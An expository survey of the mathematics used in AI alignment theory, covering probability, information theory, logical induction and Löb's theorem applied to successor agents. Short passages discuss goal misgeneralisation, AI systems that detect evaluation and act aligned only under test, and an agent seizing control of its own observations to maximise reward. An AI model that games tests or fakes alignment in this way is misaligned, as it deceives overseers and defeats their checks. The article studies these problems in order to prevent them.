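# Probability, information theory and formal logic in AI alignment theory

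## What do probability, information theory and logic have to do with AI alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue the aims people want them to. Definitions vary with the kind of system being considered. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, reserve "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, uses the term "intent alignment" for its more modest target of models that try to be helpful and honest.

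Much alignment work is experimental. Engineers train a model, look at its outputs, and train it again. Arb Research, which surveys the field every year, estimated in 2025 that this work occupied the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff. A far smaller group works on alignment theory, which uses definitions and proofs and mostly concerns agents. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives its next action from the history of its observations and actions.

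### Why testing leaves doubt

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) recounts the standard example of goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to move right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still moved skilfully to the right, even though this no longer led it to the coin.

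Testing on examples held back from training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, would not have helped here. Held-back levels from the same source also have the coin on the right, so an agent that moves right gets the same perfect score as one that goes to the coin.

The testers should have moved the coin, but the difficulty is thinking to do so. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds and selects designs) to design an oscillator. The algorithm produced a circuit that used tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have produced that design on a simulated circuit board with only the features that seemed relevant. *Learning Theory*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists other ways a model can score well in training and act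 unsafely elsewhere, including an adversary's worst-case prompt, a badly specified reward and a failure of human oversight.

A more troubling case is a system that can recognise a test. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, writes in *Returning to ARC* that current AI systems can already detect when they are being evaluated. If such a system's real aim were to be deployed as widely as possible, it would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, and further training would reward this behaviour.

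Testing still finds failures, and enough random tests bound how often a system fails on inputs of the kind tested, though not on other inputs. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) says that in AI safety generally, testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that important classes of problem are absent.

Soares and Fallenstein ask for a formal understanding of exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and exactly why that particular system should be expected to solve it. They use chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, since no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the whole tree, but it shows what a practical chess program is approximating, and hence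 why a given shortcut might work. Soares and Fallenstein admit that in many fields the application came before the theory, but they claim that this order is unacceptable where mistakes can cost lives.

### The tools, in one small game

The coin game is simple enough to introduce most of the mathematics.

Start with **Bayes's rule**. A reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing the data, called its **prior**. After the data arrive, the new probability of hypothesis *h* is

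P(*h* | data) = P(data | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(data).

Suppose a tester gives 90% to "this agent goes to the coin" and 10% to "this agent moves right", and then watches a thousand levels with the coin on the right. Both hypotheses predict everything she sees with certainty, so P(data | *h*) is 1 for each, and her probabilities stay at 90% and 10%. The tests rule out many clumsier policies, but they don't help her decide between these two hypotheses. A single level with the coin on the left would show which is right.

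A **utility function** gives each outcome a number, and the **expected utility** of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose getting the coin has utility 1 and missing it has utility 0, and that after deployment the coin is on the right in 80% of levels and on the left in 20%. Moving right then has expected utility 0.8, and going to the coin has expected utility 1. **Regret** is the difference between the best policy's expected utility and that of the policy used, so moving right has a regret of 0.2. Both policies had zero regret in the training levels, but a policy with low regret in one environment may have high regret in another.

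The classical argument for describing agents this way comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They considered an agent with preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. They showed that the agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if it meets four conditions: it can compare any two lotteries, its preferences are never circular, small changes in probability never abruptly reverse them, and mixing the same third lottery into both options in equal proportion doesn't change them. Levine considers it a serious drawback that this picture assumes unlimited computation, since exact Bayesian updating is very computationally demanding and there are exponentially many possible futures.

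Information theory measures uncertainty and how much an observation reduces it. The **surprise** of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, so either result of a fair coin toss has a surprise of one bit. **Entropy** is average surprise. The coin's position was certain in training, so its entropy was zero, but the 80/20 split after deployment raises it to about 0.72 bits.

**KL divergence** (for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average extra surprise of someone who expects distribution *s* when the data come from *r*:

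KL(*r* ‖ *s*) = Σ *r*(*x*) log₂ [*r*(*x*) / *s*(*x*)].

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. An observer who expects the coin on the right 99% of the time, when it is actually there 80% of the time, averages about 0.62 bits of extra surprise per level. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.26 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the observer had ruled out the left, the divergence would be infinite. KL divergence is central to modern AI because the first stage of training a language model lowers the model's average surprise at human text. As Levine notes, that average equals the KL divergence between human writing and the model plus the entropy of human writing, which no model can change.

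**Mutual information** is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. After deployment, the direction a coin-seeking agent moves reveals where the coin is, so the mutual information between the move and the coin's position is the full 0.72 bits. It is zero for an agent that always moves right. In the training levels it is zero for both agents, because the coin's position was already certain.

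The **Kolmogorov complexity** of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It is defined for single objects and needs no probabilities. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it, while the results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, and no program can compute it for every object. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to construct a prior for an idealised learner that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. In one common version, a program of *n* bits gets weight 2⁻ⁿ.

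A prior of this kind is a substantial assumption. Suppose the program for "move right" is ten bits shorter than the program for "find the coin and go to it". The prior then favours "move right" by 1,024 to one, and a thousand levels with the coin on the right would not change those odds.

The last tool comes from logic. A **formal system** consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements. A **proof** is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 has a proof in PA that a computer can check line by line.

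Kurt Gödel saw that a number can encode a proof, so arithmetic can express facts about proofs. For any sentence φ, the arithmetical sentence **□φ** is true exactly when some number encodes a PA proof of φ. If φ is "2 + 2 = 4", then □φ is the claim that a number with certain properties exists. Proving φ in PA is something a mathematician does, while □φ is itself a sentence of arithmetic and can appear as a line in a PA proof.

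If ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then "not □⊥" means that PA is consistent. According to **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem**, "not □⊥" has no proof in PA if PA is consistent. This is a special case of Löb's theorem, which concerns sentences of the form "if φ has a proof, then φ". Gödel's theorem matters for alignment when one agent has to judge another. An agent that accepts only what it can prove in PA cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it cannot fully vouch for a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

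### What a theorem can do

One use of mathematics is to make a vague notion exact. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this for "intelligence", with a measure that scores an agent by how much reward it collects across a wide range of environments, where the reward depends on what the agent observes. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that an agent could score extremely well by seizing control of its own observations, which is close to the opposite of what anyone would want from it. They could make this criticism only because Legg and Hutter had given an exact definition.

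A theorem can also give a guarantee under stated assumptions. RESI's model for this is cryptography. Encryption schemes were once ad hoc, and their designers patched them each time someone broke them. Then researchers defined security precisely and invented schemes, including public-key encryption, that meet the definition if certain mathematical assumptions hold. The comparison is somewhat generous to alignment, because a cryptographer's assumptions concern well-studied mathematical problems, whereas an assumption about a trained neural network, or about what its users want, is much harder to defend. Levine gives a small example in which a tool for proving inequalities returns a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician had in mind.

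Finally, a theorem can show that a guarantee is impossible. Gödel's theorem is the famous example, and the coin game contains a very small one. If the coin is always on the right, the two policies produce identical records, so no number of levels will distinguish them. This is useful to the tester, who now knows that she needs to use different levels or look inside the agent, rather than run more of the same levels.

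### Who works this way

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI, started the programme. MIRI (2024) recounts an odd beginning: its founders set it up in 2000 to bring smarter-than-human AI about as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and turned to alignment around 2003 after one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that the theory was wrong. From 2013 the institute concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematics of idealised agents. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on

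- corrigibility (whether an agent will accept correction),
- decision theory,
- uncertainty about logical facts,
- reliable reasoning in self-improving agents,
- realistic world-models,
- the learning of values.

Between 2017 and 2020, MIRI moved to engineering-heavy research. In December 2020, Nate Soares judged that this push had "largely failed". Since 2023, MIRI has prioritized policy and public communication. In its end-of-year statement, MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment research, but considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted internationally to suspend frontier AI research.

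Christiano founded ARC in 2021, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions its reputation for being unusually abstract. ARC rejects a proposed method as soon as anyone can give a plausible account of how it would eventually fail. This rules out most ideas on paper, but ARC concedes that it may miss methods that exploit some structure of real models. It now tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings and use them to predict what the network will do. Christiano, who returned in 2026 as executive director, estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

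Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents good enough to prove that an alignment protocol works under clear assumptions. It is a very small project, with a team of two and spending of about $400,000 in the year before Kosoy applied for funding to hire a third researcher (*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*).

John Wentworth and David Lorell study "natural abstractions". Shallow Review's *Theory* describes the aim of this work as a theory of how minds learn concepts and when one set of concepts can be translated into another. Timaeus, a research group, applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses geometry to explain which solutions a learning system tends to reach. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Timaeus co-founder Hoogland (2025) compares AI today to the early steam engine, whose disasters people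 could not prevent until they had a science of it.

Mathematicians and cryptographers from outside this circle entered the field in 2026. Lionel Levine's survey, dated 13 September, sorts the subject by mathematical field and includes open problems that a newcomer could attempt. The founders of RESI, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs; Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. RESI's answer to whether foundations can come fast enough is "It has to be", and it hopes AI tools will speed up the proofs.

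## How can a reasoner give probabilities to mathematical claims it has not proved?

Suppose the tester in the coin game has the complete code for the agent and the game. She needs no further observations, because the code determines whether the agent will reach the coin on a given level. But working out the answer may take more computation than she can do. People who check AI systems are often in this position, because they can have every parameter of a trained network and still not know what it will do on an input nobody has tried.

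A reasoner has **logical uncertainty** about a statement when logic already determines whether it is true but the reasoner has not worked out the answer. The best-known theory of logical uncertainty is logical induction, which five researchers at MIRI published in 2016.

### Why ordinary probability fails

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7. Suppose first that φ is true. In logic, anything implies a true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of φ. If φ is false, she must give it probability zero. Someone who hasn't computed the digit and answers "10%" breaks the rules of probability in either case. The statistician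 I. J. Good recognised this difficulty in 1950.

The usual defence of the probability rules has the same problem. Bruno de Finetti argued that rational beliefs should never allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look fair to the reasoner but together guarantee her a loss. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can make a sure profit from anyone who answers "10%". A reasoner would have to know every logical fact to be safe from every Dutch book.

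Ian Hacking, among others, proposed applying the rule about implication only after someone has proved the implication. This removes the contradiction but doesn't supply a probability before there is a proof. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, mathematicians had some reason to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, but Hacking's proposal doesn't determine how much more confident they should have become.

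Garrabrant and colleagues relax the ban on Dutch books instead. A bookmaker can win some money from their reasoner, but no bookmaker with realistic computing power can win an unlimited amount.

### A market in mathematical sentences

The first of the theory's four parts is a **deductive process**, which produces a finite set *D*ₙ of sentences on each day *n* and never removes any. In the standard example, *D*ₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's task is to assign probabilities to sentences long before this process reaches them.

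On day *n* the reasoner gives each sentence φ a **price** Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 30%. The reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at her posted price.

A **trader** is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy turns the history of prices, including today's, into orders. A trader must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to produce its strategy for day *n* grows at most polynomially in *n*. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

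To define **exploitation**, Garrabrant and colleagues need to value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. They do this with "worlds", each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day *n* if it handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes everything in *D*ₙ true. It may still hide a contradiction that the deductive process has not reached, because a limited reasoner could not yet rule it out. Write *T*ᵢ for the cash and shares that the trader gains or gives up on day *i*, and *W*(…) for their value in world *W*. The trader exploits the market if the set

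{ *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) : *n* ≥ 1, *W* plausible on day *n* }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed sum, and there is no limit to what it might gain.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader has risked less than $10. From then on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day.

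A trader can also profit from sentences that no proof will settle. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A **logical inductor** is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

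### How to compute the prices

The proof is an algorithm that starts by listing the traders. No program can decide in general which other programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial. On day *n* it runs each program for only as many steps as the paired polynomial allows, and enters no trade if the program hasn't finished. Every trader on the list is therefore efficient, and the list includes every efficient trader. Trader number *k* begins trading on day *k*.

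The algorithm then caps the traders' losses. For each trader and each whole number *b*, it makes a copy with a budget of *b* dollars, and scales down the copy's orders whenever they could overspend that budget in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so for some large enough *b* the cap never takes effect and the copy trades like the original. This *b* isn't known in advance, so the algorithm includes a copy for every *b*.

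After that it merges all the copies into a single "trading firm", in which trader *k* with budget *b* has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The firm can never lose more than

Σₖ Σ_b 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × *b* = 2 dollars.

If any one copy could gain without limit, the firm could too, since a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. Defeating the firm is therefore enough to defeat every efficient trader.

The last step finds prices that do this. For any list of prices *p*, the firm's strategy determines how many shares of each sentence it would buy, with a negative number for a sale. Adjust each price by the rule

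new price of φ = *p*(φ) + (shares of φ the firm would buy at prices *p*),

replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Because the traders' orders are continuous, so is this rule. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then applies: a continuous rule that sends a cube into itself leaves at least one point where it was. At such a point, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, or wants to buy it when its price is already $1, or wants to sell it when its price is already zero. It can't profit from any of these in any world.

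Suppose there is only one sentence, and the firm buys 2 × (0.4 − *p*) shares of it, where *p* is the price in dollars. At a price of 10 cents, the firm buys 0.6 of a share, and the rule raises the price to 70 cents. At 40 cents, the firm buys nothing and the price does not change.

A computer may not be able to write down the exact fixed point, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* in any world. Each check is finite because the firm's orders involve only finitely many sentences. These gains add up to less than $1 over all days, so the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

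### A distant digit of π

Suppose that on day *n* the reasoner must assign a probability to the sentence "the *n*th digit of π is a 7". An efficient trader can compute this digit in polynomial time, so the probability has to approach 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore choose much more distant digits, using the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7, Ack(3,3) is 61, and Ack(4,4) has far too many digits to write out. Let φₙ be the sentence "digit number Ack(*n*,*n*) of π is a 7", which is quick to write down but very slow to check.

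Suppose the price of φₙ on day *n* is always 6 cents, and about one in ten of these sentences is true. A trader who buys one share each day pays 6 cents for something worth 10 cents on average, so a thousand shares cost $60 and eventually pay about $100.

The deductive process takes so long to settle each digit that a trader who bought a share every day would accumulate more and more unsettled shares. There would always be a plausible world in which all of those were worthless, so the trader's possible losses would have no limit and it would not count as an exploiter. The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof waits for the deductive process to settle old sentences before it buys new ones, so it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Its profit grows very slowly but without limit.

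This cannot happen with a logical inductor, so its price for φₙ on day *n* cannot keep falling to 6 cents, or to any other fixed level below 10 cents. A similar argument, using a trader that sells shares, shows that the price cannot keep rising to a fixed level above 10 cents. Hence Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.1. The price of each sentence goes to 0 or 1 long afterwards, when the deductive process reaches the digit that the sentence is about.

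The argument assumes that a tenth of the digits are 7s, both overall and in any subsequence that an efficient rule could pick out, even a rule that looks at the market's prices. Otherwise the trader might happen to buy the wrong digits, or a better trader might find a pattern. This is a natural assumption for the digits of π, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't prove it.

### What a logical inductor learns

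The other properties have proofs of the same kind, each of which describes a trader that would make unlimited profits if the property failed.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The list of traders includes one with those two thresholds built in, so it wouldn't need to predict the swings.

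**Coherence in the limit.** The final prices, written P∞, obey the laws of probability. The final price is 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable sentences, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. "PA is consistent" is one of these last sentences, so a logical inductor over PA gives it a final price below 1. But for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price on day *n* of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as *n* increases.

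A logical inductor can learn to assign high probability to theorems before they are proved. If an efficient program can write out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, no matter how long their proofs are. A simpler method, which gives every sentence probability zero and changes it to 1 when a proof turns up, also assigns the right probability to each theorem eventually, but only after the proof is found.

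Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. Checking the first output might take a day, the second ten days and the third a hundred. The inductor still learns to expect, by day *n*, that the output for input *n* will be one of the three values. Its probabilities for the three values also come to add up to 1, even while it has little idea which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting new ones.

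**Calibration.** Among sentences to which the inductor assigns a probability of about 80%, the proportion that are true converges to 80%, if it converges at all. It may not converge. Suppose one distant digit of π decides whether ten sentences are all true or all false, the next digit decides a hundred, and the next a thousand. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, but the inductor will look badly calibrated for long stretches, because almost all the sentences it recently assigned 50% turned out the same way.

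Sentences of arithmetic can describe computations, including the one that sets the prices, which creates a risk of paradox. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. But their orders must vary continuously with the price, so a balancing price exists. It approaches 50 cents as *n* grows, and becomes so close that no efficient trader can determine whether it is above or below.

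The inductor also comes to price a sentence today at what it expects the price to be later. Roughly speaking,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≥ *p*,

so on learning that it will later price φ above 95 cents, the inductor would already put φ at 95% or more. The exact theorem blurs the threshold, because the sharp version fails for self-referential sentences like the one above. The result is notable because reasoners that rely only on proof cannot trust themselves in this way, for reasons that go back to Gödel's theorem.

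Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians wanted such a reasoner to have. They designed the inductor to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and then proved that ten others follow. They note that no method could have all 17. For example, if a computable method is coherent in the limit, it cannot also be guaranteed to become certain of a general statement as it sees all of its instances.

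### No guarantee for any particular day

All these results describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if somebody set all its prices to zero on day 23 or rewrote its first million days. The theory therefore guarantees nothing about the price on any given day, which is a serious weakness for anyone who must decide by a deadline whether to trust a system.

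A better algorithm couldn't fully fix this. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin ε, a day after which the price must stay above 1 − ε if the sentence is a theorem. Anyone could then find out whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against these deadlines for smaller and smaller margins. If φ is a theorem, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to a value below 1, so for a small enough ε the price will be below 1 − ε on some day after the deadline. This procedure would decide provability for every sentence of PA, which no program can do, so no program can calculate all the deadlines. Useful deadlines might still exist for narrower classes of sentences.

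The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, because each day it uses brute force to search for prices that keep a growing number of traders from profiting. Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend it for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which cannot be run but resembles practical methods that combine the advice of many experts. For a more practical version, they suggest choosing a narrow domain, using only very fast traders, and finding approximate prices by standard optimisation. Experiments would be needed to show whether those prices follow logical patterns well.

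Even an efficient logical inductor would have no way to concentrate on a question that matters, such as whether a particular program is safe to run. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of the computation it needs for a task. The missing upper bound matters a great deal for safety because an overseer often wants to know what a system cannot work out.

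### Traders with no time limit

Limiting traders to polynomial time is largely a convenience. With only linear-time traders, the same construction gives an inductor that needs less computation but misses more patterns. One can also admit every computable trader, however slow.

Giving traders unlimited time to search for proofs before each order doesn't make the theory trivial, because prices can still be wrong on the first day. The traders still can't solve uncomputable problems, such as deciding which programs halt. The criterion also forbids only unlimited profit. Even a trader that knew everything would start with a limited budget, and the market could misprice many sentences before that trader's winnings corrected it. The main drawback of removing the time limit is that no program can compute the resulting market.

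Solomonoff's method, a theory of learning from observations, and logical induction, a theory of learning about logic, each have computable and uncomputable versions, depending on the limits one sets. The difference in the experts they use is more important than computability. Solomonoff's hypotheses have to predict the observations, whereas a trader in logical induction can specialise in exploiting a single flaw in the prices. For example, if φ and "not φ" together cost less than $1, a trader can buy both and profit without estimating how likely φ is.

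A market that somehow posted the final prices P∞ from the first day would fail the criterion. A trader could take a sentence that the axioms don't settle and buy whichever answer is cheaper, for at most 50 cents. It could then take a second unsettled sentence and bet that its first answer and the cheaper answer to the second are both right, for at most 25 cents, and so on. Its purchases would never cost more than $1 in total, yet in the plausible world where all its answers are right, the value of its holdings would grow without limit. Exploitation includes possible gains in any plausible world, even a very improbable one, so an exploitable market's prices aren't necessarily badly informed.

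### From beliefs to decisions

Asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a mathematician could sensibly answer that there would be elliptic curves of a kind many people thought impossible. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, the only answer from logic has been the useless one that everything would follow, because a contradiction implies every statement. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that a logical inductor would give sensible answers to such questions before the proof arrives, but they did not prove that it would. In the limit, the inductor gives the false statement probability zero, and probabilities conditional on that statement are not guaranteed to be reasonable.

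An agent faces this problem whenever it chooses between actions. A deterministic agent will take only one of its options, so supposing that it takes any other contradicts the facts about its own code. Suppose an agent that consults a logical inductor can take either $5 or $10. If the inductor initially gives a high probability to "if I take the $10, I will get nothing", the agent takes the $5 and never tests the belief. The belief is then true in logic, because a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Traders who bet on it therefore lose no money, and whether the agent makes this mistake can depend on the order in which the inductor's algorithm lists its traders.

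*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) builds its theory around decisions instead. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high reward. If the agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, it will test a hypothesis that recommends the $10, find that the promised reward arrives, and learn to follow that hypothesis. The obvious drawback is that the agent must also try bad options, which costs little when the stakes are $5 but is unacceptable when a single trial does irreversible harm.

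The same theory covers games, where each player's environment includes other players trying to predict it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that assuming logical omniscience leads to contradictions here, because the environment can contain a description of the agent. They prove a "folk theorem", a result about which outcomes players can settle into over the long run. Folk theorems typically allow many outcomes, some much worse for everyone than others, so this kind of rationality would not by itself make agents cooperate.

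The proposed uses of logical induction in alignment are still mostly theoretical. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted an ideal against which engineers could judge practical systems that reason about programs, themselves and their own effects on the world. Some newer work uses the framework to ask what an action is. If a predictor's forecasts about its own body also control that body, some of them come true because it makes them, and a logical inductor could learn which ones. On this view, an action is a belief that comes true because the predictor holds it, but the idea is still a sketch and no theorem supports it yet.

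In 2026 Levine suggested a more specific use for logical inductors, in AI agents that can read each other's code before they interact. An agent that requires a proof that the other will cooperate gets only two results, "proved" or "not proved in the time available". A logical inductor would give it a probability for "this program will cooperate with me" while the search for a proof continues. The theorems support such probabilities over a long sequence of similar encounters but give no assurance about the first one.

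## Can programs that reason about proofs trust and cooperate with each other?

An agent that acts only on what it can prove is attractive for safety, because a sound proof system never proves anything false. Difficulties arise when the agent has to reason about another agent of the same kind, such as its replacement or a stranger whose code it has read. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is central to both cases. It implies that an agent cannot vouch for a successor that reasons exactly as it does, but it also makes it possible for two strangers to cooperate in a game where cooperation normally fails.

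### Löb's theorem

Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Leon Henkin asked about the opposite, a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. Does H have a proof? Neither answer leads to an obvious contradiction. Löb showed that H does have one, as a special case of a general result:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Anyone who trusts PA believes "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this implication only for the sentences it already proves.

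The proof uses three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. Write ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ".

- (a) If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. PA can check any proof that actually exists.
- (b) ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). PA knows that proofs can be joined together.
- (c) ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA can prove fact (a) about itself.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, Gödel's methods provide a sentence ψ with ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ is "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Assuming ⊢ □φ → φ, the argument runs as follows.

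1. ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the definition of ψ.
2. ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from 1 by (a).
3. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from 2 by (b).
4. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from 3 by (b) again.
5. ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by (c).
6. ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from 4 and 5.
7. ⊢ □ψ → φ, from 6 and the assumption.
8. ⊢ ψ, from 7 and the other half of the definition.
9. ⊢ □ψ, from 8 by (a).
10. ⊢ φ, from 7 and 9.

The argument resembles an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which seems to prove that he does. Löb's version uses provability instead of truth, so it proves φ only under the assumption that PA proves □φ → φ. Gödel's second theorem is the case where φ is a contradiction, because □φ → φ is then equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent.

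The ten steps also work if □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" instead of "PA proves", provided that the three conditions hold and sentences can refer to themselves. Standard logics of knowledge include the axiom that whatever is known is true, so they satisfy the assumption of Löb's theorem for every φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics widely used in game theory and computer science become inconsistent for this reason when self-referential sentences are added, and proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

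### Vouching for a successor

Suppose a program controls a chemical plant and may open a valve only after proving in PA that doing so is safe. It has designed a faster replacement that follows the same rule. Before handing over control, it searches for a proof that the replacement will never open a valve unsafely.

Let *s* be the sentence "opening valve 12 tomorrow is safe". By reading the replacement's code, the controller can prove that the replacement will open the valve only if □*s*. To conclude *s* from □*s*, the controller must also prove □*s* → *s*, and by Löb's theorem it can do so only if it can already prove *s*. Delegating is then pointless, because the controller has done the replacement's work itself.

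If the controller added "if □φ, then φ" to its axioms for every φ, where □ now means provability in the enlarged system, that system would prove every sentence, including contradictions, because Löb's theorem applies to it too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which approve building agents similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent that rewrites its own code faces the same obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds a harder version, in which an agent must build a trustworthy successor that is more intelligent than itself. People building advanced AI face a similar problem.

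Löb's theorem creates a problem for the theory of justified trust. The obvious definition, "accept whatever a reasoner like me would conclude", is inconsistent, so researchers need a different one. The theorem won't stop any trained neural network from building a successor, because networks act without first proving things in PA.

### Ways round the obstacle, and their costs

The simplest solution gives each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be PA, and let each later system Tₖ₊₁ consist of Tₖ plus the axiom "if Tₖ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. An agent that uses T₁₀ can vouch for a successor that uses T₉, which can vouch for one that uses T₈. The eleventh agent uses PA and cannot vouch for a successor that also uses PA. It is also odd to weaken the proof system at each step when the agents are meant to improve.

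Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described endless chains in which the proof systems never fall below a chosen strength. One method, parametric trust, adds a symbol κ to the language, which stands for some unspecified whole number. For every φ there is an axiom:

if κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The system is consistent even though it refers to itself. If κ is 0, the axioms are trivially true. If they are all true when κ is some number *n*, then everything the system proves is true at *n*, which is what the axioms require when κ is *n* + 1. By induction, they are true for every value of κ.

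The controller's goal then becomes "no unsafe valve opens in the next κ days". If the replacement takes over tomorrow and acts only on proofs of safety for κ days, the controller can conclude that the plant will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. It checks today's action itself, which makes κ days in all. Every generation can use the same system and the same argument. However, the axioms are true even when κ is 0, so the system can never prove that κ is greater than 0, and the controller can't prove that its safety guarantee covers any time at all.

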